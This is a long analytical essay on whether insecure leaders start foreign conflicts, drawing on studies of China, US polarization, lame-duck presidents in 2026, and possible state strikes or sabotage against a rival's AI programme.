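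In the first half of 2010, for example, the exchange lost a third of its value. Chinese officials lectured American visitors about the South China Sea, and the American ambassador reported that China would "stomp around and carry a small stick". When the market steadied in July, China agreed to a presidential visit to Washington and resumed military exchanges. But the United States had announced a large arms sale to Taiwan that January, and Barack Obama had met the Dalai Lama in February. China usually reacts angrily to both, regardless of share prices.

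Brookings reports that diversion may account for as much as 40 per cent of the disputes China starts with the United States, which looks too high. Share prices fell this much in about three months out of twelve. Suppose China starts one dispute in each of the nine ordinary months and two in each of the three months with such a fall. Six of the 15 disputes, or 40 per cent, then begin in months with a fall. But three of those six would have happened anyway, so the falls account for only three of the 15, or 20 per cent.

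These findings are compatible with Fravel's account of Chinese wars because the disputes were mostly words and gestures that China later took back. As with American drone strikes and the shelling in Donbas, domestic politics seems to affect small, reversible actions more than decisions to go to war. The data end in 2010, two years before Xi came to power. The Brookings article predicts that he will use such tactics more than his predecessors did because he has made more enemies among senior officials.

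### What conflict does to Chinese opinion

If quarrels protect Chinese leaders by making the government more popular, surveys taken during them should show a rise in support. Yue (2021) tested this for the islands dispute in *Harnessing the Masses*. A large national survey happened to be under way when Chinese activists landed on one of the islands on 15 August 2012, so Yue could make the same kind of before-and-after comparison as Seo and Horiuchi.

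Hostility to foreigners rose. Yue used trust in Americans as a stand-in for trust in the Japanese, which the survey did not cover. It fell by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, from an already low level. But people did not become more satisfied with their government. They considered corruption, unemployment and health care just as serious as before, and thought no better of local officials. The estimate for corruption is precise enough to rule out a fall in its perceived seriousness of more than about 0.15 points on the same scale.

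Yue then surveyed the same internet users three times during the trade war with the United States, in August 2018, during a truce in January 2019, and in August 2019 after the truce had broken down. Their opinion of the United States was 0.1 to 0.2 points worse on a five-point scale when the trade war was more intense. Their attachment to being Chinese citizens did not change.

Yue suggests that dislike of foreigners and loyalty to one's own country are separate feelings, and that a crisis mainly affects the first. The invasion of Ukraine had a similar effect in Spain, where it strengthened national identity without improving opinions of politicians. The 2012 survey asked about local officials because people are reluctant to criticise national leaders, so it could have missed a rally behind those leaders. The internet users he studied were also richer and better educated than most Chinese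 people.

Alkon and Logan (2025), in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, tested another way discontent might lead to conflict, in which unhappy citizens want a tougher foreign policy and their leaders provide it. They showed Chinese survey respondents video and other media about the coronavirus and the economic slowdown. The material had strong direct effects on respondents, but domestic conditions did not change what they wanted from foreign policy. This result held across hundreds of versions of the analysis.

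Yue's results suggest that people who support a policy don't give more support to the government that carries it out. Leaders may still believe that conflict makes them popular. Chinese respondents say in surveys that they would support defending the Senkaku Islands against Japan, and even invading them, and an official who reads those polls could easily assume that the government would gain support by doing so.

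### How the party manages protest

China's government has more control over its citizens than most governments that might want a diversion. The party censors the internet, tells newspapers and broadcasters how to cover events, and has members in workplaces and neighbourhoods throughout the country. It tolerates some local protests, such as those over land, because they show it which provincial officials govern badly. Fravel argues that these tools usually end unrest long before a leader would think of starting a war.

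China's government responded to the country's most widespread protests in decades with repression and then concession. In November 2022, people in many cities protested against its strict COVID-19 rules. The police used mobile phone data to find participants, and the protests ended within days. The government dropped most of the rules the following month.

However, a government with tight control at home can still create a diversion abroad. Russia's government arrested protesters while stirring up hostility to Ukraine. Control of the news also makes a diversion easier to stage, because the government can decide how much of a foreign quarrel people see and can claim success whatever happens.

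Fravel adds that China would find it hard to choose an opponent. It could easily defeat the Philippines over a reef in the South China Sea, but the Chinese public would expect a victory and be unimpressed. The public cares much more about Taiwan, but an attack on it could fail, and a failed attack could bring down the leader who ordered it. The leaders Haynes describes as needing to prove their competence face the same difficulty.

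#### When nationalist protest limits the government

Anti-foreign protests are the hardest kind for the party to manage. The demonstrators are repeating what they learned at school and from state television, so stopping them makes the government look unpatriotic. But a crowd that begins by denouncing Japan may go on to ask why its own government is so weak. The party has usually allowed such protests briefly, then shut them down.

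A government that has allowed nationalist protests will find it harder to back down. In the earlier example of a bargaining range, the leader of state A would accept as little as 50 per cent of a disputed territory, and state B would concede up to 70 per cent. Suppose that, after a week of protests, the public would see any compromise as a betrayal, and that this would hurt A's leader as much as losing 25 per cent of the territory. The leader would then need at least 75 per cent, which is more than B would concede. Nationalist protests can therefore lead to war even if the leader never wanted a diversion and allowed them only to strengthen his negotiating position.

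Foreign governments may also misread the protests. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* points out that outsiders could take officially encouraged anger as a sign of real resolve, a bluff, an attempt at diversion or a factional struggle. A rival that wrongly takes it for a bluff may refuse to compromise and end up at war.

Public pressure to stand firm can weaken as a conflict becomes more expensive. In survey experiments with over 3,000 people during the trade war, Yue described different outcomes to different respondents and asked whether they approved of the government's conduct. Respondents approved of standing firm because it protected China's reputation, but they disliked the economic cost. In August 2018 the cost affected their approval less than a fifth as much as reputation did. By January 2019 it mattered about half as much, and among people with friendlier views of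 the United States the two mattered about equally. A Chinese government that wanted to end a costly confrontation might therefore find the public more willing to accept a compromise after some months than at the start. However, the experiments concerned tariffs, and people may be less willing to accept a compromise over territory or after soldiers have died.

### Slowing growth and closing windows

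The political scientists Michael Beckley and Hal Brands take a darker view of China's troubles. They argue that the most dangerous country is often a "peaking" power, one that has risen quickly but whose growth is slowing while its rivals unite against it. Its leaders have great ambitions and strong armed forces, but now see that their chances will get worse. Beckley and Brands cite Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941.

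Their argument combines two motives. The first is diversion, as they expect China's leaders to rely on nationalism as "a crutch for a wounded regime" when growth slows. The second is the fear of decline that motivates preventive strikes. Foreign Policy made the same distinction in 2024, reporting that American officials were watching for signs that China might become aggressive either to distract its people or "to lock in gains while it still can".

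The two motives can lead to very different behaviour. A leader who wants to distract people needs a public quarrel, and can stop once the trouble at home has passed. One who fears that decline will soon end the chance to act wants a lasting gain, such as control of Taiwan, and has good reason to prepare in secret. An economic recovery would remove both the need for a diversion and the fear of decline, so we cannot infer the motive from the state of the economy. The choice of target and the amount of publicity are better clues.

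Beckley and Brands' reading of China's history is closer to Fravel's than the argument over diversion suggests. In *What Will Drive China to War?* they write that China attacks one enemy to frighten others, and that it "turns violent when confronted with the prospect of permanently losing control of territory". The second claim is much like Fravel's finding that China fights when its position in a dispute is getting worse. Beckley and Brands disagree with Fravel about whether a national slowdown has the same effect as a setback in a particular dispute.

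Slower growth need not mean that China's chance to take Taiwan is fading. A country whose growth falls from 8 to 4 per cent a year is still gaining on a rival that grows by 2 per cent. China could also go on building ships and missiles faster than Taiwan can prepare for them, even while its economy disappoints. Its leaders would think their chance was fading only if they expected the military balance around Taiwan to turn against them or Taiwan to move permanently out of reach.

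The recent record offers Beckley and Brands little support so far. Chinese growth roughly halved between 2010 and 2025, but China has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its worst clash in decades came in June 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones on their disputed border and at least 20 Indians died. China did not disclose its own deaths until the following February, and a government trying to rally the public would be unlikely to conceal them for so long.

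### China's position in 2026

China is under considerable strain, though far less than in 1962 or 1989. A property slump that began in 2021 has wiped out a large part of many families' savings. The economy grew by 5 per cent in 2025, according to official figures, but consumer prices did not rise, a sign that people were reluctant to spend. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 added to the strain, because China buys much of its oil from the Gulf.

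Xi has led the party since November 2012 and has no obvious successor. The next party congress is due in autumn 2027, when he will be 74 and could seek a fourth term as leader. It is hard to judge from outside whether he is insecure. He has removed many of the country's most senior generals, which could mean that he fears a plot, or that he is strong enough to dismiss anyone he likes. By Valenzuela Correa and Smith's measure, he is a long-established autocrat, and such leaders start more disputes than new ones do. However, his 14 years in power put him slightly past the point at which, by their estimates, autocrats start the most disputes.

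The accounts discussed above predict different things if China's troubles get worse.

| Account | When conflict becomes more likely | Form it would take | When the trouble passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting the public | Public discontent grows | A visible clash with a disliked country | Tension falls |
| Protection from other officials | Senior officials lose money or position | Loud threats and public gestures | Private diplomacy within months |
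| Deterring exploitation | A rival presses a claim while China looks weak | A limited attack or lasting show of strength | China reacts less sharply to challenges |
| Closing window | Leaders expect the military balance to worsen | A surprise attack for a lasting gain | The danger remains if the balance is still worsening |

The historical cases fit the third row best. The second row has good statistical support for threats and gestures, but not for war. The surveys are evidence against the first row. The fourth depends on what Chinese leaders believe about the future military balance, which cannot be inferred from past unrest.

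China's record also has no case of gambling for resurrection. The party was in serious trouble in 1962 and 1989, but neither Mao nor Deng responded with a desperate war. Fravel reasons that the risk of failure makes Chinese leaders cautious about Taiwan. Under the threshold rule, that caution would weaken in a leader whose colleagues were about to remove him. There is no example in China's history since 1949 of how such a leader would behave.

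The third and fourth rows lead to conflicting advice for other governments. If Chinese leaders fear exploitation, pressing them harder during a slump could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. If they are looking for a last chance to take Taiwan, Taiwan's friends should strengthen its defences as fast as they can. The same shipment of missiles could discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed, or convince Chinese leaders that the United States was taking advantage of their weakness.

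## American instability and how rivals respond

Chinese leaders have long feared that foreigners would exploit their country's internal troubles, and American officials now fear the same for their own. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2018 that political polarization might be the greatest long-term threat to American security, because adversaries take advantage of it. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol to try to overturn his election defeat. Jake Sullivan, who became national security adviser that month, later said that adversaries had looked at the attack and wondered how to benefit from it.

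Instability might also make the United States more likely to attack another country. Whether it does depends more on what the president stands to gain than on how rivals see the United States.

### How a rival might react

*Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (Myrick and Wang, 2024) sets out four ways rivals might respond to American polarization. The one American officials worry about is emboldening. This assumes that rivals believe division weakens or distracts the United States, perhaps because Congress is deadlocked, and then decide to exploit it.

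Rivals might instead become more cautious. If Chinese leaders expect American politicians to look for a foreign scapegoat, they may avoid disputes that would make China the target, a response known as strategic conflict avoidance. A rival that is fairly content with its position may also relax if it thinks the United States is withdrawing from the world, since it then has less American influence to resist.

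Both effects could operate at once on different issues. A rival would then press harder where its own vital interests are at stake and the United States cares less, and avoid quarrels elsewhere. Alternatively, division might change nothing, because rivals may think that partisan disputes have little effect on American power, or may find American policy so unpredictable that they prefer to wait.

Long-term trends can't show which of these is right. American polarization and Chinese assertiveness have grown over the same decades, but China's growing power alone may explain its behaviour.

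### A survey experiment in China

In March 2022 Myrick and Wang surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China. Half first read four screens of text and pictures that the researchers had adapted from the Communist Party's main newspaper. This material covered American polarization, including the Capitol attack. The other half went straight to the questions.

Reading about polarization made no difference to how assertive people wanted China to be towards the United States. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the two groups about nine times in ten. There was also no difference on Taiwan or the South China Sea, the two issues respondents thought mattered more to China than to the United States, so the survey does not support selective assertiveness either.

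Respondents who had read the material were less likely to say that the two American parties agreed with each other. But they were no more likely than the other group to expect the United States to become weaker, less active abroad or less hostile to China. The emboldening argument therefore failed at its first assumption, because respondents did not treat division as weakness.

One objection is that Chinese people already knew about American polarization, so reading about it again told them little. Myrick and Wang reply that people who had already absorbed the emboldening argument would expect the United States to become much weaker, whereas respondents on average expected it to become only slightly weaker. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the experiment measures the effect of thinking about polarization, and respondents could have settled their view of its consequences years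 before.

Respondents were also ordinary internet users, who were richer and better educated than most Chinese people. A few leaders with intelligence reports on the readiness of American forces would decide whether to blockade Taiwan. Public opinion may limit what those leaders can do, but it is poor evidence of what they think.

### Rival governments after the Capitol attack

Myrick and Wang studied governments directly, examining how eight rivals of the United States (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, Syria and Venezuela) behaved before and after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They used a database that draws on news reports and scores each act by one government towards another from −10 (fighting) to 10 (the most cooperative acts). A threat scores −6 and a public criticism −2. They kept only acts by foreign ministries and armed forces, which left 1,553 in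 the 60 days on either side of the attack.

Myrick and Wang compared the change in the eight governments' behaviour towards the United States with the change in their behaviour towards other countries, because the governments might have become more hostile to everyone that month. Suppose their average score towards the United States fell from 0.5 to −0.5, while their average towards other countries fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The estimated effect of the Capitol attack would be −0.8, which is the fall of 1.0 towards the United States less the fall of 0.2 towards other countries.

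They found a small, mostly verbal increase in hostility that did not last beyond two weeks. On 7 January the database recorded 13 Chinese acts towards the United States, five of which were accusations or criticism. A Chinese spokeswoman, for example, contrasted American reactions to the Capitol attack with American descriptions of the protests in Hong Kong. Such remarks may have been meant for audiences at home. By the 50-day mark the estimate had become slightly positive, perhaps because rivals did not want to provoke the newly inaugurated Joe Biden.

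Even the short-lived increase is uncertain. It was statistically significant only in the five-day and ten-day comparisons, and Myrick and Wang's checks suggested that in the five-day comparison, behaviour towards the United States and towards other countries may already have been diverging.

They also found no increase in hostility towards countries under American protection, including Taiwan. This is useful evidence because a rival that wanted to exploit American weakness would probably pressure an ally before confronting the United States itself. Ukraine was not in that group because it had no American defence agreement. Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border that spring and invaded the following year. Both events came after the 60 days, and these data cannot show whether the Capitol attack influenced them.

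A major military operation takes months to plan, so a study covering only 60 days would miss most of the serious consequences of emboldening rivals. The database would also miss secret acts, such as an intelligence agency breaking into a computer network. The Capitol attack was also brief. Congress confirmed Biden's victory within a day, and he took office two weeks later. A rival could have concluded that American politics was chaotic without expecting the armed forces to stop working.

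Some evidence suggests that American instability frightened China. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told the Senate in September 2021 that he had telephoned his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again two days after the Capitol attack. He made the calls because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. A government with that fear might stay quiet, as the caution hypothesis predicts, but it might also put its forces on alert or strike first. Instability can therefore be dangerous even if no rival sees it as an opportunity.

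### Why civil conflict is different

Evidence from countries with worse internal trouble suggests the opposite. Myrick and Wang cite studies from 2008 and 2022 that found that states weakened by internal conflict are more likely to become targets in militarized disputes. They also cite Stephen Walt's argument that revolutions weaken a state and so tempt its enemies to invade or demand concessions. This supports Blainey's view that trouble at home encourages other states to attack.

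Some of those disputes may have begun without any foreign power deciding to exploit the country's weakness. Civil wars cross borders, as the Tibetan revolt did in 1959. Rebels shelter in neighbouring countries, and governments arm one side or the other. Disputes of this kind are less likely for the United States, which has only two land neighbours, both much weaker than it is.

A civil war also ties down the army, which party polarization does not. The effect on a rival depends on how close it already was to acting. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by seizing territory from an American ally if the United States stayed out, and would lose 30 if the United States intervened. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of intervention is below 25 per cent. If American division lowered its estimate from 80 to 60 per cent, it would still not attack, but a fall from 30 to 20 per cent would lead it to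 start a war.

Rivals did not react in 2021, which suggests that ordinary polarization, and even a violent riot, did not make the United States nearly unstable enough for them to act. They might still react to something much worse, such as two claimants to the presidency giving orders to the armed forces.

### The president's position in December 2026

Donald Trump has just over two years left in office, and the Constitution bars him from winning another term. In an average of polls on 1 December, 38.1 per cent of Americans approved of him and 59.5 per cent disapproved (Stanton, 2026, *How Trump's approval rating changed 4 weeks after midterm loss*).

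Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in the November elections. From 3 January 2027, the Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and 259 or 260 of the 435 House seats. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that this was, by some measures, the Democrats' best result since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, and expects the defeat to make Republicans more willing to oppose Trump.

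Several commentators quickly warned that the defeat would not restrain him abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Is a Lame Duck* (2026) suggests that a weakened president could pursue a sharper foreign policy. A lame duck is a leader who cannot serve another term. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a *Newsweek* newsletter that lists earlier examples. George W. Bush sent more troops to Iraq after losing Congress in 2006, and Bill Clinton bombed Serbian forces over Kosovo in 1999 without formal congressional authorisation. Barack Obama restored relations with Cuba and completed a nuclear agreement with Iran after his party's defeat in 2014.

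The examples show that lame ducks can still act abroad. They are weaker evidence that lame ducks are more warlike, since both of Obama's actions were agreements with old enemies. A few memorable cases also cannot show whether these presidents would have behaved differently if they had faced another election.

### Whether a final term makes war more likely

Theories of leaders' survival differ on how a term limit should affect the risk of conflict. If leaders avoid risky wars because voters would punish failure, a leader who cannot run again has less to fear. If leaders instead start conflicts to win elections, a term limit removes the motive. A third view, which political scientists call the permanent referendum, is that term limits make little difference because a president always needs public support to get anything through Congress.

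Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, compared leaders in 48 democracies from 1976 to 2000. In an average year, a leader had about a 1 per cent chance of starting a militarized dispute with any particular neighbour or major power. The chance was about 0.6 percentage points higher for leaders in their final term, an increase of more than half. The difference was only marginally significant in their main analysis, though a different statistical method gave stronger support.

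They also tested whether a weak economy affected the two kinds of leader differently.

| Comparison | Change in the yearly chance of starting a dispute |
|---|---|
| Final-term leader instead of one who can run again, normal economy | +1.0 points |
| Final-term leader instead of one who can run again, weak economy | +0.4 points (may be chance) |
| Weak economy instead of normal, leader who can run again | +0.4 points |
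| Weak economy instead of normal, final-term leader | −0.1 points (may be chance) |

A weak economy made leaders more likely to start disputes only if they could run again, as diversionary theory predicts. But the estimates do not imply that term limits make leaders peaceful, because final-term leaders seem to have lost a reason to be careful as well as a reason to create a diversion.

The comparison has weaknesses. A country that never allows re-election contributes only final-term leaders, so some of the apparent effect may reflect differences between countries. The definition of a weak economy is also broad. It covers any year in which output was below its long-term trend, although a stricter definition gave similar results.

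*Democratic peace and electoral accountability*, which uses data on 177 countries from 1816 to 2001, also suggests that elections restrain leaders. Democracies rarely fight one another, but those whose leaders faced binding term limits were as prone to conflict as autocracies. This tells us little about how an American president would treat China or Iran, because neither is a democracy.

*Term Limits, Leader Preferences, and Interstate Conflict* (Carter and Nordstrom, 2017) found that lame ducks were, on average, less likely to start conflicts than leaders who could serve again, the opposite of what Zeigler and colleagues found. The difference appeared among dovish leaders but not among hawks. One possible reason is that doves sometimes have to act tough to satisfy voters and can stop once they no longer need votes, while hawks follow their own preferences in either case.

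The most relevant evidence comes from *Presidential political ambition and US foreign conflict behavior, 1816-2010*, which found that presidents who still had political ambitions were more likely to start international conflicts. A president at the end of a career should therefore be less likely to start one. This fits Hess and Orphanides' finding about presidents who could run again in a weak economy. However, the constitutional term limit dates only from 1951, and by 2010 only five presidents had served a term after which it barred them from running. Most of the other presidents without ambition had chosen to retire or had lost their party's support, and they may have been unlike Trump in other ways.

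If a final term frees presidents to follow their own preferences, Trump's views matter more than his poll ratings. He condemned the wars in the Middle East when he first ran for president in 2015, but in 2026 he launched an attack on Iran that few Americans had favoured beforehand. That May he told his cabinet, "I don't care about the midterms". Lindsay (2026) points out in *Trump Says He's Not Watching the Clock on Iran* that he had reason to say so even if it was untrue, because admitting to electoral pressure would have encouraged Iran to hold out.

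### Legacy

A president who cannot win another election may still care about how history will judge him. The Steady State (2026), in *The Lame-Duck Danger Zone*, argues that this gives Trump a strong incentive to act quickly and recklessly abroad. But a desire for a legacy does not always favour war. Drezner (2026), in *American Foreign Policy For the Next Two Years*, says Trump might make new threats against Canada, but might also collude with Russia or China at the expense of Ukraine or Taiwan. A president who wanted to be remembered for a grand bargain with China would have a reason to avoid war with it.

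The desire is most dangerous when a president already expects history to remember him for a failure. He is then much like a leader gambling for resurrection, except that he is trying to save his reputation instead of his office. Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq fits this description, though he may simply have thought it the best policy. The failure Trump would most obviously want to reverse is the unfinished war with Iran. Before the elections, he spoke of possible action against Iran once they were over, according to Newsroom America's summary. Like Germany's leaders in 1917, he would be tempted to escalate a war already under way.

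### Legal risk

Trump also faces investigations. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts inquiries into alleged corruption and national security, with subpoenas early in 2027. On election night, the Democrat due to lead the House's main oversight committee told the administration to "lawyer up".

Chiozza and Goemans argue that leaders fight when they fear punishment after losing office, but this fear gives them a reason to fight only if war can keep them in power or protect them afterwards. Zeigler and colleagues suggest that a leader might try to overturn a term limit under cover of war. That would be very hard in the United States, which held presidential elections on time during the Civil War and the Second World War. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029 whether or not an election takes place.

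Congress could remove him sooner by impeachment, but conviction takes 67 votes in the Senate. The Democrats would need 11 Republicans, so his safety depends on his own party's support. By Morgan and Bickers' reasoning, that gives him a motive to use force if it pleases Republican voters. But the Iran war split his movement, and a quarter of his 2024 voters opposed it, according to Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026).

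A popular war might also help a Republican win in 2028, and a friendly successor would be less likely to prosecute him. Suppose his party has a 30 per cent chance of winning the election, which a military victory would raise to 40 and a defeat would lower to 20. By the threshold rule, a war would help only if the chance of winning it was above 50 per cent. The effect would also have to last until the election, and George H. W. Bush lost his about 20 months after winning the Gulf War. The 2028 election is 23 months away, so any such motive should be weak in 2027 and stronger in the months before the vote.

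Bill Clinton's bombing of Iraq in December 1998 shows how hard it is to identify a diversionary motive. He was in his final term, and the strikes began the day before the House was due to debate his impeachment. Opponents accused him of creating a diversion. But United Nations weapons inspectors had just reported that Iraq was obstructing them, and the House still impeached him that week.

### What the new Congress can prevent

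Democrats will have enough votes to pass a resolution ordering an end to a war, if Senate procedure allows a simple majority, but Trump can veto it. Overriding the veto would take two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need the support of about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A war powers measure on Iran passed the Republican-controlled House in 2026 by 215 votes to 208, with only four Republicans in favour.

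Congress has more control through funding. Brookings reported in June that the administration had proposed $200 billion in extra military spending and then quietly withdrawn the request, even though the armed forces were reportedly short of cash. A president needs Congress to pay for a long war, but can order a few nights of air strikes with weapons the military already has. This fits Howell and Pevehouse's finding that opposition in Congress discourages large operations but not small ones. Investigations may also make officials more careful. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will use hearings and subpoenas to examine, among other things, how the military uses artificial intelligence to plan wars.

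### How rivals treat a departing president

Final-term presidents do not seem to attract many more attacks. The study of American presidents found no link between ambition and becoming a target. Zeigler and colleagues found no clear effect across 48 democracies with their main method, but another method suggested final-term leaders were targeted more often.

Negotiations may be a bigger problem. Haynes found in 2012 that term limits make presidents less effective in crisis bargaining. A foreign government may think it can refuse an American demand and wait for the next president, but that president may be no easier to deal with. The JOP Blog's *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation* reports that when a crisis is likely, new leaders tend to be more hawkish than those they replace.

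Waiting is also risky for a rival if the president wants a result before leaving office. Suppose Iran would accept an agreement worth 40 to it today but expects one worth 60 from Trump's successor. It will reject anything below 60 unless it fears an attack in the meantime. If Trump won't leave the matter to his successor, he must then accept a worse agreement or use force, and Iran may not know which he will choose until he acts.

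## A strike on a rival's AI programme

Neither China nor the United States has openly attacked the other's AI programme, and the statistical studies of insecure leaders include no comparable attack on a nuclear-armed state. Any conclusion about whether an insecure leader would order such an attack is therefore an inference from other kinds of conflict.

A strike could range from a cyberattack that quietly spoils the training of an AI model, through sabotage by an insider or the killing of leading researchers, to the bombing of data centres. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that everyone would know about a large bombing raid, but the victim might never trace the other methods to their source. A leader who wants to rally the public needs an attack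 that people can see, while one who only wants to slow the rival down has good reason to keep it secret.

### When a state might attack first

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether the race to AGI could tempt states into preventive war. After examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

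If they are right, the state in the lead may be the more dangerous one. This is plausibly because a state with AGI knows what it would lose if a rival caught up and may expect its new capabilities to protect it from retaliation, while a state that is behind would have to risk war based on a forecast.

Their analysis depends on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in the newsletter *Import AI 430*:

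- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, or expect it to make excessive demands once it is stronger.

The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first state to get AGI to keep its lead. Such leaders might gamble on war if they thought they could avoid a general war as fatal as falling behind. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

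The four variables don't include the leader's hold on office. The working paper cites Jessica Weeks's 2008 article on audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer for backing down from a public threat. But that research is about how states make their threats believable, not whether insecure leaders start more wars.

Domestic politics could still affect how a leader judges each variable. An insecure leader may suffer less from a failed strike than the country would, and may care less about the national balance of power than about what a rival's AGI would do to the regime. Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues suggests why AGI's effects on the balance of power and on the regime could differ. He argues that AGI would not remove mutual nuclear vulnerability, because no state could realistically test a plan to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, and the enemy could use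 decoys or cut its systems off from outside networks. Even a state that AGI had made far richer and stronger could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon worries more that AGI will spread weapons of mass destruction to small groups and make it easier to subvert whole societies. An authoritarian leader who already fears a revolt might find subversion more frightening than invasion. A preventive strike would also help that leader stay in power, and it would be almost impossible to separate this motive from the preventive one.

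Leaders act on what they believe, as Mueller points out, so a leader who wrongly expects a rival's AGI to be decisive may attack anyway. RAND's paper on the geopolitical risks of the race, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk against an unclear danger.

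### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that states could restrain one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Expecting this, each state would have less reason to try. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same case, arguing that a state close to superintelligence (AI vastly smarter than humans in virtually every domain) would be a national security emergency for its rivals.

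Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls it compelling but objects to threatening attack to limit a rival's AI. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. This would make a strike less likely to work, which should discourage both a leader with strategic motives and one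 who needs a success.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to show why restraint is hard to maintain. Root's basic model has the same structure as this example with invented payoffs. China and the United States each gain 3 if neither sabotages the other, and 1 if both do. If only one sabotages, it gains 4 and its victim gets nothing. Each state does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Adding the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that both states share, such as losing control of AI or its spread to others.

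These models treat each state as a single actor, but deterrence by sabotage also requires a government that can back down without losing power, and an insecure one may not be able to. A leader who has promised that AGI will rescue the economy could lose office by halting the project under foreign pressure. In 1982 Argentina's junta faced a similar problem, because giving up the Falklands would have ended its rule. Domestic weakness could therefore make the threat of sabotage less effective, even if it did not make the leader want a conflict.

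### Stokes's proposal and the attacks in the Gulf

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered how the United States might respond if China were about to reach AGI first. Wilkins (2026) reported the proposals under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The recommendations in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) are more cautious than the headline. Stokes wants the government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better ways of tracking progress towards AGI.

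Stokes does say that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the front-runner's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins quotes him as saying that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes regards bombing data centres as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*, a French account of the proposals.

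Stokes also disputes one of the main motives for a strike, the belief that AGI would automatically make the first state to build it dominant. He argues that the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be impractical. A leader who accepted this would have less reason to risk a war over a rival's breakthrough.

Iranian drones had already struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain in March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, Balents (2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps then published a list of dozens more possible targets belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

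Iran was retaliating against countries that were already bombing it, so the attacks are poor evidence about whether a government at peace would strike first. Iran also showed no sign of trying to stop the United States from reaching AGI. The attacks do show that governments at war will treat civilian data centres as targets. They also suggest that an attacker can hit a rival's companies in a third country, which is less dangerous than bombing a nuclear power's own territory.

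### What an insecure leader would gain

Successful covert sabotage brings no rally, because the public never learns of it. Suppose a leader has a 30 per cent chance of keeping office. Secret success would raise that only to 31 per cent, while failure and exposure would lower it to 25. By the threshold rule explained earlier, sabotage would need an 83 per cent chance of success before it improved the leader's chance of keeping office. American drone strikes fit this reasoning, since unconfirmed strikes did not become more common before elections.

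A leader could leak the operation afterwards and claim credit. But this would pressure the rival to retaliate, which secrecy was meant to prevent.

An open strike could rally the public behind a leader, but a data centre is an unpromising target. Most people could not name a Chinese or American data centre, whereas Argentines had cared about the Falklands for generations. The nearest precedents are Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear facility in 1981 and the American strikes on Iran in June 2025. There is no clear evidence that either greatly helped the leader who ordered it. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so both attacks were far safer than a strike on China or the United States would be.

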